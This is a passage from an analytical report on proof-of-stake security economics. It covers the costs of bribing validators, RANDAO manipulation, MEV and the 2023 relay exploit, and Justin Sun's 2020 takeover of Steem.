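A voter is pivotal if its vote changes the outcome. Suppose each of the 100 holders has a 1% chance of being pivotal. By taking a bribe, a holder makes the 30% fall one percentage point more likely, which costs it on average

0.01 × 0.3 × $10 million = $30,000.

A briber who offers each holder slightly more than this can buy all 100 votes for about $3 million, a hundredth of what the single owner would want.

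More generally, if n holders share a stake S equally and each is pivotal with probability q, the total bribe is

n × q × d × (S / n) = qdS.

The number of holders cancels out of the total bribe, so splitting up the stake makes bribery cheaper only by lowering q, the chance that a holder's decision is pivotal. That chance depends on what the holders expect of one another. If the briber needs all 100, a holder who expects the other 99 to accept is certain to be pivotal, and the total is $300 million again. If the briber needs 50 and each holder accepts with probability 50%, the chance that exactly 49 of the other 99 accept is about 8%, and the total is $24 million. If each accepts with probability 60%, q falls to just under 1%. A briber can therefore save money by recruiting more people than it needs, or by convincing them that the others have already agreed.

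Whether a validator is tempted by a bribe also depends on the bribe's terms. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes "guided" bribes, which reward a validator for following instructions, from "effective" bribes, which pay only if the attack succeeds. When everyone expects an attack to fail, a guided bribe is still attractive to a small validator, but an effective bribe offers it nothing because it can't make the attack succeed.

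The $3 million figure leaves out some practical difficulties. Some holders will refuse on principle or for fear of prosecution, and the briber has to approach 100 people without any of them exposing the plan.

### A bribe that the briber never pays

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that costs the briber nothing if it works. The target is a SchellingCoin, a system in which people vote on a question of fact. Anyone who votes with the majority earns a reward P, and everyone else gets nothing. Voters are supposed to tell the truth because each expects the others to.

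Suppose the true answer is 0 and the attacker wants the system to accept 1. The attacker makes a binding promise, for example through a contract on Ethereum. If the majority votes 0, anyone who voted 1 will receive P plus a small amount ε. If the majority votes 1, the attacker pays nothing. A voter then faces these payoffs:

| | Majority votes 0 | Majority votes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes 0 | P | 0 |
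| Votes 1 | P + ε | P |

Voting 1 pays more in either case, so self-interested voters choose it, 1 wins, and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise credible. With 1,000 voters and a reward of $10, the attacker needs only about $5,000, because fewer than half of the voters can be on the losing side.

In Houy's argument about a rich enemy of the network, holders sell cheaply because they expect the enemy to win. Here, voters do better by siding with the attacker even if they are sure it will lose. In Deb and colleagues' calculation, a $3,000 bribe destroys $3 billion of stake in the same way.

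Buterin also applies the idea to proof of work. At the time, a Bitcoin block paid 25 bitcoin, so an attacker could promise miners 25.01 bitcoin for mining on its branch if that branch lost. Buterin assumes the attacker double-spends against many people at once, so no single victim has much reason to fight back.

One remedy is to require a deposit from voters and take more of it from the losing side when the vote is closer. The bribe then has to exceed the deposit, not just the reward. Voters could also agree that 51% will vote honestly while 49% take the bribe, so that the attack fails and the attacker has to pay. But each honest voter would earn more by joining the 49%, so the agreement is likely to break down. Buterin concedes that proof of work has survived in practice, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic, and adds that with enough altruism even simple proof of stake would work.

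*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a later post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the basic game may be somewhat resistant to such bribes. It also mentions a remedy used by UMA, a service that settles questions of fact by token vote. UMA pays voters in a token that should lose value if the service proves corrupt. This gives small voters little reason to vote honestly, since their own votes hardly affect whether the token falls. It works better on a voter with most of the weight, who is always in the majority and earns P either way. The attacker's promise is worth nothing to that voter, who has a reason to vote truthfully because the token's price could fall.

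### Why small miners are cheaper to bribe

Budish estimated the cost of bribing miners from what they would lose if the attack succeeded. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* argues that this estimate is far too high when miners are small, because a briber only has to compensate each miner for the expected loss caused by its own participation. A miner twice as large loses twice as much from a successful attack and is roughly twice as likely to determine whether the attack succeeds, so it wants about four times the bribe. A network with half as many miners, each twice the size, therefore costs about twice as much to corrupt.

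Newman designs a bribe that miners receive block by block. A miner who adds a block to the attacking branch gets the reward the block would have earned on the public branch, plus a bonus that depends on how much the block improves the attack's chances. The bonus is large enough to persuade every miner below a certain size, so each of them can expect the others to accept. The attack is then almost certain to succeed, so a single block hardly changes its chances and the bonuses are small.

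The worked example is an attack on Bitcoin that replaces about a day's worth of blocks. Miners who together have 60% of the computing power are open to bribes, and none of them has more than 5%. If the attack succeeds, they lose about three years of future income. Compensating miners in full for that loss would have cost about $25 billion at 2023 prices, but Newman's scheme had an expected cost of about $310 million. In a second version, 80% of the power belongs to miners with no more than 3% each, and the cost falls to $33 million.

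Those figures are averages. If the attacker is unlucky, the payments could reach $60 billion in the first case and $21 billion in the second, and miners have to believe that the attacker could pay them. Newman suggests insuring the risk, but it is hard to imagine who would sell that insurance. Cooperation between a few large miners can also defeat the scheme. In one example, 25% of the power is honest and the bribe is enough for miners with up to 20%. Two miners with 15% each who decide together have 30%, so the bribe is not enough for them. If they join the honest side, it has 55% of the power and the attacker can't get a majority.

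Slashing makes Ethereum relatively immune to this kind of bribery. Validators lose their deposits even if their votes made no difference, so the bribe they require no longer depends on q, the chance that their vote is decisive. If the protocol takes the whole stake and the price doesn't fall, each of the 100 small holders would want $10 million, and bribing them all would cost $1 billion, the same as bribing the single owner. Dispersed holders are still cheap to bribe where slashing doesn't apply, as in DAO votes and censorship.

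Validators can also help an attacker by exiting, which the protocol allows. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working code for three bribery markets on Ethereum. One buys votes for a competing branch, another pays validators to bias the random numbers that select proposers, and the third pays them to exit, which increases the briber's share of the remaining stake. In a model where the briber sets a price and validators then respond, the briber's best offer for an exit is 9.23 ether per validator, worth about $34,000 at the time.

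That is affordable for one validator but expensive at the scale of an attack. To go from 20% of the stake to a third, a briber would have to get half of all other stake to leave, about 17.5 million ether. At 9.23 ether for every 32 staked, this would cost $11.9 billion at the October 2026 price, and Ethereum's exit limit would spread the exits over ten months. The briber could instead reach a third by buying and depositing 8.8 million ether, which would cost $20.6 billion at the same price, but the briber would own the coins afterwards.

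### What large owners do for the others

Economists call the owner of a large share of a company a blockholder. *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) explains why other shareholders can benefit from having one. Supervising managers is expensive and benefits every owner, so small shareholders leave it to others. A blockholder receives enough of the benefit to make supervision worthwhile even if no one else contributes.

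In the running example, suppose that checking every software change and proposal costs $500,000 a year and prevents a 1% loss in the network's value, or $100 million. The 10% holder saves $10 million, so it would pay for the checks. Each of the 100 small holders saves only $100,000, so none would pay for the checks alone, and they would have to organise to split the cost.

Blockholders also use their power to benefit themselves, for example by steering contracts to other companies they own. Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private Benefits of Control*, estimated the value of such benefits from the extra price that buyers paid for controlling blocks in 39 countries. It averaged 14% of the value of a company's equity, which suggests that buyers expected control to bring them benefits that other shareholders don't get.

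Whether a large shareholder helps or harms the other shareholders depends partly on how closely its votes match its ownership. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, studied 1,301 companies in East Asia. Companies were worth more when their largest shareholder owned more of them, and less when that shareholder's share of the votes exceeded its share of the ownership. For a network, this suggests that a large stake is reassuring only if whoever votes with it also owns it.

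### Who decides in DAOs

Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, collected about 450 votes held on the blockchain by Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap up to December 2022. For each vote, they counted the smallest number of voters who together had at least half of the tokens cast. The three or four largest voters could have decided almost every vote.

The total number of voters made little difference. Uniswap averaged 773 voters per proposal, and Lido averaged between six and seven. These counts include only those who took part, who together usually voted with about 5% of all tokens. The counts are of addresses, so the number of people may be even smaller.

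Large holders don't always get their way. The venture capital firm a16z opposed a proposal to launch Uniswap's exchange on another network, BNB Chain, and lost. Some of the delegates a16z had assigned votes to supported the proposal. By spreading its votes among delegates, a16z had given up some control while keeping its financial exposure.

Lido is a liquid staking service that takes a 10% fee from its customers' rewards and shares it with the firms that run its validators. Its DAO sets the fee and chooses those firms by vote. In the period that Falk and colleagues studied, a handful of voters could therefore decide who would run a large part of Ethereum's validators, and they needed to own Lido's governance token, not ether, to do so.

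### Stake owned and stake operated

Perepelitsa (2026) reports in *The Financialization of Proof-of-Stake* that Lido and the largest exchanges have historically accounted for more than half of all staked ether. *A Detailed Comparative Analysis of Blockchain Consensus Mechanisms* (2025) puts Ethereum's Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of parties that could together disrupt the network, at two or three.

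Counts like these exaggerate how easily Lido could act as a single party, since many separate firms run its validators. The counts also combine an operator's own coins with its customers'.

Bitmine is different because it stakes its own ether. It held 6,070,092 ether, or 4.97% of the supply, by 10 November 2026, according to Reiner's *BitMine's ETH Treasury Nears 5% of Ethereum After $20M Buy* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bitmine Reports 86% of Ether Holdings Staked, Nears 5% Supply Goal* (2026) reports that the company aims to hold 5% of the supply and had staked 86% of its ether in late October. If it staked the rest, its share of all staked ether would rise from about 12% to nearly 14%. A 30% fall in ether's price would cost Bitmine more than $4 billion, but its shareholders would bear that loss, while its managers decide what the validators do.

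An operator that stakes for customers has much less to lose. Suppose one manages the $1 billion stake from the example for 100 owners. At a return of 3%, the stake earns $30 million a year, and a 10% fee brings the operator $3 million. If the business is worth twenty times its annual fees, it is worth $60 million. A 30% fall in price reduces that by $18 million, and the operator loses all $60 million only if every customer leaves. The table compares the three arrangements.

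| Who has the $1 billion stake | Smallest bribe if the price falls 30% and there is no slashing | Smallest bribe if the protocol takes the whole stake and the price does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | $300 million | $1 billion |
| 100 owners, each pivotal with probability 1% | $3 million | $1 billion |
| One operator for 100 owners | $18 million to $60 million | About $60 million, plus any compensation it has to pay |

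An operator who stakes customers' coins can act alone, as a large owner can, but can be bribed for a fraction of the amount. Slashing deters the operator less because the protocol confiscates the customers' coins. Newman makes a similar point about mining pools. If the person who controls a pool keeps 1% of its profits, a bribe sized for a small miner can win over the controller of a pool a hundred times as large.

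Pooled stake gives the least protection of the three arrangements relative to the power it confers. A large owner is harder to bribe than many small owners when slashing doesn't apply, but relying on a large owner means other holders depend on that owner never finding an attack that pays more than $300 million.

### Do staking rewards make the rich richer?

A validator with more stake earns more rewards, and restaking them gives it more stake still. This seems to favour large holders, but if everyone restakes, their expected share of the coins doesn't change. Roşu and Saleh (2020), in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency*, illustrate this with ten investors who own one coin each. The protocol gives a new coin to one of them at random. With probability 10% a given investor wins it and owns 2 of the 11 coins, and with probability 90% its share falls to 1 in 11. On average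 its share is

0.1 × 2/11 + 0.9 × 1/11 = 1/10,

the same as before. Large holders win more often, but their share also falls further each time they lose.

Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* that a participant's average share of the stake stays constant, but they worried about how widely individual results could vary around that average. They imagined a network that starts with 50 coins and pays 50 more for every block, as Bitcoin did in its early years. Whoever wins the first few blocks gains a huge advantage, so a participant who begins with a third of the stake is likely to end up with almost nothing or almost everything.

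They assume that nobody adds or withdraws stake and that everyone restakes all rewards. Let v be the initial share, T the number of blocks, and R the total rewards as a multiple of the initial stake. With the same reward for every block, the variance of the final share is

v(1 − v) × R² / ((T + R)(1 + R)).

Luck matters on a new network with few coins and large rewards, but hardly at all on Ethereum today. In the Bitcoin example, R and T are both 1,000 after 1,000 blocks, so the standard deviation is about 33 percentage points for someone who started with a third. On Ethereum, R is about 0.026 over a year and T is about 2.6 million. For a validator with 12% of the stake, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0005 percentage points. The true figure is even lower, because Ethereum shares most rewards among voters instead of paying them all to one proposer.

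The two papers appear to disagree about how rewards should grow because the effect of growth depends on the time horizon. Fanti and colleagues prove that increasing rewards in proportion to the total stake gives the smallest spread over a fixed period. Roşu and Saleh confirm this, but show that the spread becomes very large if such growth continues indefinitely. With constant rewards, the spread levels off. For an investor who starts with half the coins, the long-run standard deviation of their share is 29 percentage points if the network began with two coins and pays one per block, but only 1.1 points if it began with 2,000.

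Roşu and Saleh also let investors trade coins. Buying more coins brings more rewards, but newly issued coins dilute the value of existing ones. For investors who care only about average returns, the two effects cancel out, so there is no reason to hoard. The model assumes that everyone pays the same price for coins and that large holders have no cost advantage in running a validator.

Holders' shares of the total stake change when some restake their rewards and others spend them. At Ethereum's yield of 2.63%, a holder who restakes everything for ten years ends up with 30% more stake than one who started with the same amount and spent the rewards. Rich holders can more easily afford to restake their rewards.

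Control can also become more concentrated while ownership stays the same. Fanti and colleagues calculate that when someone with 0.1% of the stake joins a pool with 20%, the variance of their returns falls by a factor of about 250. More predictable returns attract customers to pools even when everyone's average return is the same, and pool operators gain influence without owning any more coins.

Newer models add income from outside staking, and their conclusions conflict. Perepelitsa divides ether holders into investors, who can also put money elsewhere, and consumers, who need ether to pay for transactions. Investors' outside wealth grows, and they stake part of it. Ethereum's rate of return falls by about 29% each time the total stake doubles. Eventually the return is so low that consumers stop staking, and investors hold the entire stake.

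This result requires the outside investment's variance to be larger than its expected return. A share index with an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 16% has a variance of 2.6%, so it doesn't meet the condition in dollars. It probably would in ether, which the model uses to measure wealth, because ether's price moves so much. The prediction therefore applies to institutions that keep their accounts in ether, which few do. It also concerns investors as a group and does not imply that any one of them would gain control.

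Tang (2026), in *Proof of Stake Economy under Centralized Exchanges*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In this model, validators also trade coins on an exchange, their purchases raise the price, and large trades cost disproportionately more. In simulations, more of the supply ends up staked and the stake spreads out among validators. Tang thinks this partly justifies Bitmine's strategy of buying and staking ether. But the model assumes that validators are interchangeable and that each treats the total amount of staking as unaffected by its own choices. These assumptions poorly describe a company with 12% of the stake. Tang also leaves aside the security risks of validators who trade.

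Stakers can also earn income by building blocks. On Ethereum, specialised firms called builders assemble profitable blocks and pay proposers to use them. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) models a design that makes this market part of the protocol. Builders who also stake can earn money even when the protocol doesn't select them as proposers, so they accumulate capital faster. In the same model, though, percentage growth slows as a participant's stake increases, so the advantage comes from building blocks rather than from having a large stake.

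In all of these models, validators follow the rules. Fanti and colleagues also consider a validator that withholds its blocks to displace other validators' blocks, on a network that follows the longest chain. Restaking the extra rewards increases its advantage. If total rewards over a period equal 10% of the initial stake, a validator that starts with a third of the stake can raise its expected share to at most about 37%.

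## Can a large staker profit from deviations too small to move the price?

A fall in price deters only misconduct that traders notice and care about. The theft of a treasury makes the news, but a validator that withholds an occasional block or puts its own trade ahead of someone else's usually doesn't. For deviations like these, d is close to zero and the deterrence inequality shrinks to

B < L.

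If a deviation neither moves the price nor triggers slashing, any gain makes it worthwhile. Even if the price falls by 0.01%, the 10% holder in the running example loses only $100,000.

### Hidden blocks on longest-chain networks

Research on such deviations began with Bitcoin. Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed that a miner can earn more than its share by selfish mining, keeping a new block secret and building on it while everyone else builds on the block before it. If the miner finds a second block before anyone else finds one, it can later publish its branch and displace its rivals' blocks, but if a rival is faster, the miner may lose the hidden block.

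A staker avoids that risk if it knows the schedule of proposers in advance. Suppose it will propose the next two blocks and someone else will propose the third. It hides its two blocks, so the third proposer builds on the block before them. The staker then publishes both blocks, which form the longer branch, and the network drops the third proposer's block. The staker has made all the surviving blocks instead of two out of three.

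Longest-chain networks normally derive the random numbers for their lottery from the ledger. *Formal Barriers to Longest-Chain Proof-of-Stake Protocols* (Brown-Cohen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) proves that every such design has one of two weaknesses. If stakers can work out some blocks ahead whether they will win, they can mine selfishly without risk. If the draw instead depends on the most recent blocks, each branch has its own lottery, so a staker who loses on the main branch can easily check whether it has won on a slightly older one and publish a block there. In a simple model, a staker who does this publishes about twice as many blocks as an honest one.

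Slashing can't stop this. Software can prove misconduct only if a staker uses the same coin to sign two blocks with the same timestamp, or to build on a block that ranks below one already made with that coin. A staker who keeps each coin under a separate key can avoid producing such evidence. The staker then looks like an honest participant with a slow connection, so a rule that punished one would punish both. How much the staker earns depends on the reward scheme. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the designers of the Ouroboros and Snow White protocols have proved that deviating can add only a small fraction to rewards.

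Ferreira and Weinberg (2021), in *Proof-of-Stake Mining Games with Perfect Randomness*, ask how large a staker must be to profit if the random numbers come from a perfect outside source. Honesty is an equilibrium if nobody can do better by deviating while everyone else is honest. They prove the following about longest-chain networks:

- With outside randomness, honesty is an equilibrium if no staker has more than 30.8% of the stake.
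- With outside randomness, a staker with 32.5% can earn more by deviating.

The corresponding threshold for Bitcoin-style mining is about 32.9%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had shown that the proof-of-stake threshold is zero without outside randomness, so even the smallest staker can gain by deviating. Stakers have slightly more room to cheat than miners because a miner must choose a block's predecessor before starting the costly search for a valid block, while a staker can wait until it publishes the block. The 10% holder in the running example has a third of the stake, just above the range in which honest behavior is known to be its best strategy. These results assume that slashing completely deters stakers from publishing two blocks for the same time slot.

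### Choosing Ethereum's next proposers

Voting-based protocols also need a lottery to choose proposers. In protocols such as Algorand, participants check privately whether they have won. *Optimal Strategic Mining Against Cryptographic Self-Selection in Proof-of-Stake* (Ferreira, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) presents the first concrete way to profit from manipulating this kind of lottery.

Ethereum's lottery uses a running random value called RANDAO. Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 slots, and each slot has one proposer. The proposer signs the number of the current epoch, and the software mixes a hash of this signature into the running value. Each proposer has only one valid signature per epoch, so it can't try several and pick the best. But it can withhold its block, which leaves the value unchanged. The value at the end of an epoch determines who proposes blocks in the epoch after next.

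Withholding is useful only at the end of an epoch, because any honest proposer who comes later changes the value unpredictably. A staker with the last slot can compare two future schedules, and one with the last k slots can compare 2ᵏ. For example, a staker with 25% of the stake averages eight blocks per epoch. Suppose it has the last slot and calculates that it will get seven blocks in the future schedule if it publishes and ten if it withholds. By withholding, it gives up one block now and gains three later.

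The benefit grows faster than the stake. A staker with 5% has the last slot in one epoch out of 20, and choosing between two schedules gains it about 0.3 blocks on average. A staker with 25% has the last slot in one epoch out of four, and the choice gains it about 0.9 blocks, because its number of blocks varies more from one schedule to another. The larger staker also has at least the last two slots in one epoch out of 16, compared with one in 400 for the smaller.

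Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, computed the best possible strategy. It accounts for the value of getting an epoch's final slots, which allow further manipulation. For a staker with 20% of the stake, the last slot of an epoch is worth 0.90 blocks in future gains, and the last two together are worth 1.66.

A staker can gain more by also removing other people's blocks, as Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues (2025), in *Forking the RANDAO*, show. Suppose an attacker with a share α of the stake has the second-last slot of an epoch and the first slot of the next, and an honest proposer has the slot between them. The attacker builds its first block secretly and votes for it during both slots. The honest block receives 1 − α of a slot's votes. The attacker then publishes its second block on top of the secret one, and the protocol gives every punctual new block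 a temporary bonus worth 40% of a slot's votes. The attacker's branch wins if

2α + 0.4 ≥ 1 − α,

which means α must be at least 20%. The honest block drops out of the ledger, and its signature no longer affects the lottery. Longer runs of slots allow smaller stakers to do the same.

The table gives the share of blocks a staker can get with each strategy. The Bitcoin figures assume that honest miners build on the attacker's branch whenever two branches are equally long.

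| Share of stake or computing power | Ethereum, withholding only (Alpturer and Weinberg) | Ethereum, withholding and removing blocks (Nagy and colleagues) | Bitcoin, selfish mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 5.24% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% | 10.92% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% | 23.52% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% | 38.06% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% | 56.74% |

These gains are modest in dollar terms. At the staking level and yield of September 2026, all Ethereum validators together earn about 1.15 million ether a year. Even if proposers received all of it, a staker with 20% of the stake would gain only about 7,800 extra ether a year by withholding, or $18 million at the October price. The coins it stakes are worth $20.6 billion, so a lasting price fall of 0.09% would cancel a year's gain. But nobody could distinguish a fall that small from ether's daily price movements. An operator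 that stakes for customers would keep only its fee on the extra income, perhaps $1.8 million, but its customers would bear most of any fall in price.

### Have large stakers done it?

Large stakers have had many opportunities to profit by withholding blocks. The best example in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* (Wahrstätter, 2023) is an epoch in which Lido's validators had the last eight slots, so they could choose among 256 schedules by publishing or withholding each block. They published every block and received seven slots two epochs later. By withholding four blocks, they could have received 16 slots, or 12 after subtracting the four they gave up, but Lido's roughly 30 operators would have had to coordinate.

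Nagy and colleagues examined Ethereum's history from September 2022 to October 2024. They counted 12,883 epochs in which Lido's validators published all their final blocks but would have done better by withholding at least one. In 80 other epochs, the validators missed a final block. If they had done so to manipulate the lottery, they should have received unusually many slots afterwards. They received 746, slightly fewer than the roughly 752 expected by chance. For the exchange Coinbase, the figures were 222 and 228.

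The study found only two cases in which Lido's validators displaced an honest block in a way that could affect the lottery. Each time they received eight slots instead of seven, which is too small a gain to show intent. Alpturer and Weinberg also compared the rate of missed blocks across positions in the epoch. Validators missed 0.95% of blocks on average, and the rate was no higher at the end of the epoch, where a manipulator would have a reason to miss them.

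The price argument may explain part of this restraint, but the rewards are also small. Wahrstätter calculated that Coinbase could have gained about seven blocks in the first week of July 2023, or 0.2% more than the expected 3,528, at the risk of its customers finding out. A single missed block is easy to explain as a fault, since outsiders can't calculate the signature that the validator withheld, but repeated misses would show up in statistical tests. Removing an honest block leaves better evidence, because its proposer has already published the signature and anyone can calculate how the lottery would have gone if the block had stayed.

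Researchers have proposed several remedies. Longer epochs reduce the gain because a smaller proportion of slots fall at the end. A verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a fixed time however many computers work on it, would prevent proposers from learning the result before they have to choose. It is difficult to deploy. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, test a penalty for missing any of the last eight slots. If a staker misses C of them, it pays the following for each miss:

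κ × (8 − i)/8 × (1 + C/8).

Here i is the number of slots remaining after the missed one, and κ sets the overall size of the penalty. Missing only the last slot costs 1.125κ, missing only the eighth from the end costs 0.14κ, and missing all eight costs 9κ. If κ is large enough, a staker can gain at most a small amount by deviating from honest behavior. Small stakers would lose little to the penalty, since they miss only 1% to 2% of their slots, at random times.

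### Ordering, delay and paid exclusion

So far we have assumed that every block is worth the same, but some are worth far more because of the trades in them. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is what a proposer can earn by including, excluding, inserting and reordering transactions. In a sandwich attack, for example, a trader buys a token just before someone else's large purchase and sells it just afterwards, so the other buyer pays a higher price.

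A staker with 20% of the stake gets about 20% of the opportunities to extract value from single blocks. Its size gives it a special advantage only when it controls several blocks in a row. Suppose a decentralised exchange charges a 0.3% fee, and its price for a token drifts away from the price elsewhere. Trading on the gap is profitable only when the gap exceeds the fee. A staker who controls several consecutive blocks can keep rivals out, wait for a larger gap and pay the fee once.

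A staker with consecutive blocks can also manipulate lending services that rely on a token's average price over several blocks. The attacker pushes the price away from normal and excludes the trades that would correct it, which can force the service to sell borrowers' collateral cheaply. Alpturer and colleagues model this as a bonus worth ten blocks for anyone with at least five in a row. The manipulation then raises the income of a staker with 30% by just over 10%, compared with 4.8% when all blocks are worth the same. For a staker with 10%, the gain is 1.9% in both cases. The bonus is hypothetical, and the paper describes systematic profits from consecutive blocks as weak on Ethereum today.

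Stakers can also sometimes predict that a particular block will be lucrative, for example when a popular token goes on sale at a fixed time. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* calculates that stakers who temporarily pool 33% of the stake could secure a chosen slot with 99.5% probability. A validator too small to exploit its influence over the schedule can sell that influence instead. One contract in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* lets the owner of an epoch's final slots reveal its signatures, collect bids for the possible schedules and carry out the schedule with the highest total bids.

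Proposers can also profit by publishing their blocks late. A later block can contain more transactions and reflect newer prices on other exchanges. Ethereum limits this with a deadline four seconds into each slot. If a block arrives after that, many validators vote for the previous block, and the next proposer may drop the late one if it has less than 20% of the votes. A large staker risks less when it also owns the next slot, because it won't drop its own block.

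A staker that owns the next slot also loses less by skipping a block. On Ethereum, the block after a missed slot has been measured to earn about twice the usual protocol reward, because it can include the votes left over from the missed one. Unclaimed trading profits may also pass to the next proposer, though missed slots are too rare to show how often this happens. When Alpturer and colleagues assumed that 40% of a skipped block's value carried over, the best result for a staker with 20% of the stake rose only from 20.68% to 20.70%. Nagy and colleagues found no correlation between trading profits and manipulation of the lottery in blocks that three large staking firms had displaced.

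Paid exclusion is easier to arrange but harder to sustain. If a transaction carries a $10 fee, a rival can offer a proposer $11 to leave it out. The next proposer may include it twelve seconds later, so keeping it out for a minute means paying $11 for each of five slots, or $55 in total. A staker with 30% of the stake has only a 0.24% chance of holding any given five slots in a row, so the briber usually has to deal with several proposers. A one-minute delay is unlikely to move the coin's price, and slashing doesn't apply.

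### The 2023 relay exploit

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in roughly twelve seconds at the expense of automated traders on Ethereum. They exploited a weakness in MEV-Boost, the software most validators use to get blocks from specialised builders.

The relay first shows the proposer only the header of a builder's block, which is a short summary, and releases the transactions once the proposer has signed it. Otherwise, a proposer could read the builder's profitable trades and rearrange them for its own gain. Prosecutors said the brothers planned for months and used bait trades to attract bots that tried to buy ahead of those trades. The brothers' validator signed a header with false values, and a bug caused the relay to release the transactions. The brothers then published a different block in which they sold tokens to the bots instead of buying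 them.

The brothers' validator risked slashing by signing two blocks for the same slot, but even its whole deposit of 32 ether would be worth $75,000 at the October 2026 price, or 0.3% of what the brothers made.

The losses fell on a few traders, so ether's other holders had little reason to sell. If the price had fallen, a large owner would have lost more than the brothers. A lasting fall of 0.2% would cost Bitmine about $25 million on its staked ether. But the exploit required only one slot, so a network can't prevent such exploits by ensuring that its largest stakers have a lot to lose.

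### The law as part of the incentive

The brothers faced a further risk that the deterrence inequality leaves out. If F is the cost of legal punishment and q is the probability of receiving it, an attack is unprofitable when

B < L + d(S − L) − dH + qF.

When d is close to zero and slashing is small, qF provides nearly all of the deterrence. If the chance of punishment is 10%, for example, the punishment must be as bad as losing $250 million to deter someone from taking $25 million.

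American prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences in May 2024. It was the first federal case about a scheme of this type. The jury deadlocked at their trial in 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* (2026) reports. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.*, prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal a judge enters after a jury deadlocks.

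Clarke ruled that prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false values in the header did not affect the relay's behaviour. Clarke also noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market whose rules prohibited them. The ruling left open whether the brothers had broken other laws that prosecutors had not charged them under.

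The acquittal lowers q for anyone considering a similar exploit, though spending two and a half years under indictment is itself a punishment. A listed company such as Coinbase or Bitmine still has more to fear from prosecutors than an anonymous validator does. But a staker who merely withholds a block at the end of an epoch makes no statement, so wire fraud would probably be even harder to prove.

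## How did exchange-held coins take over Steem in 2020?

Steem is a proof-of-stake network built for social media. Its best-known application is the blogging site Steemit, which pays authors in the network's coin, STEEM, when other users vote for their posts. In March 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of Tron, replaced all 20 of Steem's elected block producers in less than an hour, largely by voting with coins that belonged to customers of cryptocurrency exchanges.

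### How Steem elects its block producers

Steem uses delegated proof of stake, in which coin holders elect a small committee to produce the blocks. Twenty of the committee's 21 seats go to the candidates with the most votes, and the last rotates among the runners-up. Seventeen members must approve a change to the network's rules, and such a change can do almost anything, including freezing someone's account.

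Holders must lock their coins to vote. Unlocking takes 13 weeks, with a thirteenth of the coins released each week. Holders can vote directly or name a proxy. Each locked coin gives one full vote to each of up to 30 candidates. If the most popular producer has 100 votes, someone with 101 locked coins can give 101 votes to each of 20 new candidates and win every elected seat.

A small group of producers held most of the committee's seats long before Sun arrived. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) found that 18 producers held 17 of the seats in the eight months to August 2018. In one snapshot of the votes, 19 of the top 20 producers had the support of at least two of the three largest voters.

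### The founder stake

In March 2016, Steem's founders started the network earlier than announced and mined about 80% of the first coins before most people knew it was running. Their company, Steemit Inc., promised to spend these coins on development and never to vote with them. One block producer's post, *Softfork 0.22.2 // The Steema Carta*, describes this as a bargain in which users tolerated the company's huge stake as long as it kept the promise.

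On 14 February 2020, Steemit announced that Sun had bought the company, reportedly for just under $8 million. The purchase included the founder stake, which Sun put at 65 million STEEM. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the stake was about 20% of the supply, while Feichtinger and colleagues give 30%. Sun planned to move STEEM onto Tron's network, and his representative later said that the purchase contract did not restrict how he used the coins.

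The block producers acted first. On 23 February, a majority of them adopted a software update that froze five accounts belonging to Steemit, according to *Wolf Witness Statement* (Wolf, 2020). By the next day, all but one or two of the top 20 producers were running it. The Steem community's *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* lists 12 operations that the accounts could no longer perform, including transfers, sales and votes. The producers described the update as temporary and reversible but set no end date.

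Some users thought that blocking votes would have been enough. They argued that if Sun began to unlock his coins to vote from other accounts, the 13-week process would give everyone plenty of warning. A supporter of the freeze replied that even one week's instalment, about five million STEEM, would probably make its owner one of the five largest voters.

### Forty-four minutes on 2 March

Sun couldn't vote with the frozen coins, so he needed other people's. He turned to the exchanges Binance and Huobi, and to Poloniex, an exchange he owned. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues (2023), in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, used the blockchain's records to reconstruct what happened on 2 March:

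- In the first 27 minutes, three accounts locked STEEM worth $7.47 million. They and six others named the same proxy.
- In the next eight minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had almost no other support. All 20 won seats, and every former producer fell exactly 20 places in the ranking.
- In the last nine minutes, the new producers lifted the freeze. The founder stake then voted for them too.

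The three exchanges had locked more than 42 million STEEM, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?* Their customers would have had to wait up to 13 weeks to withdraw those coins, so Sun's side promised another update to cut the wait to between one and three days.

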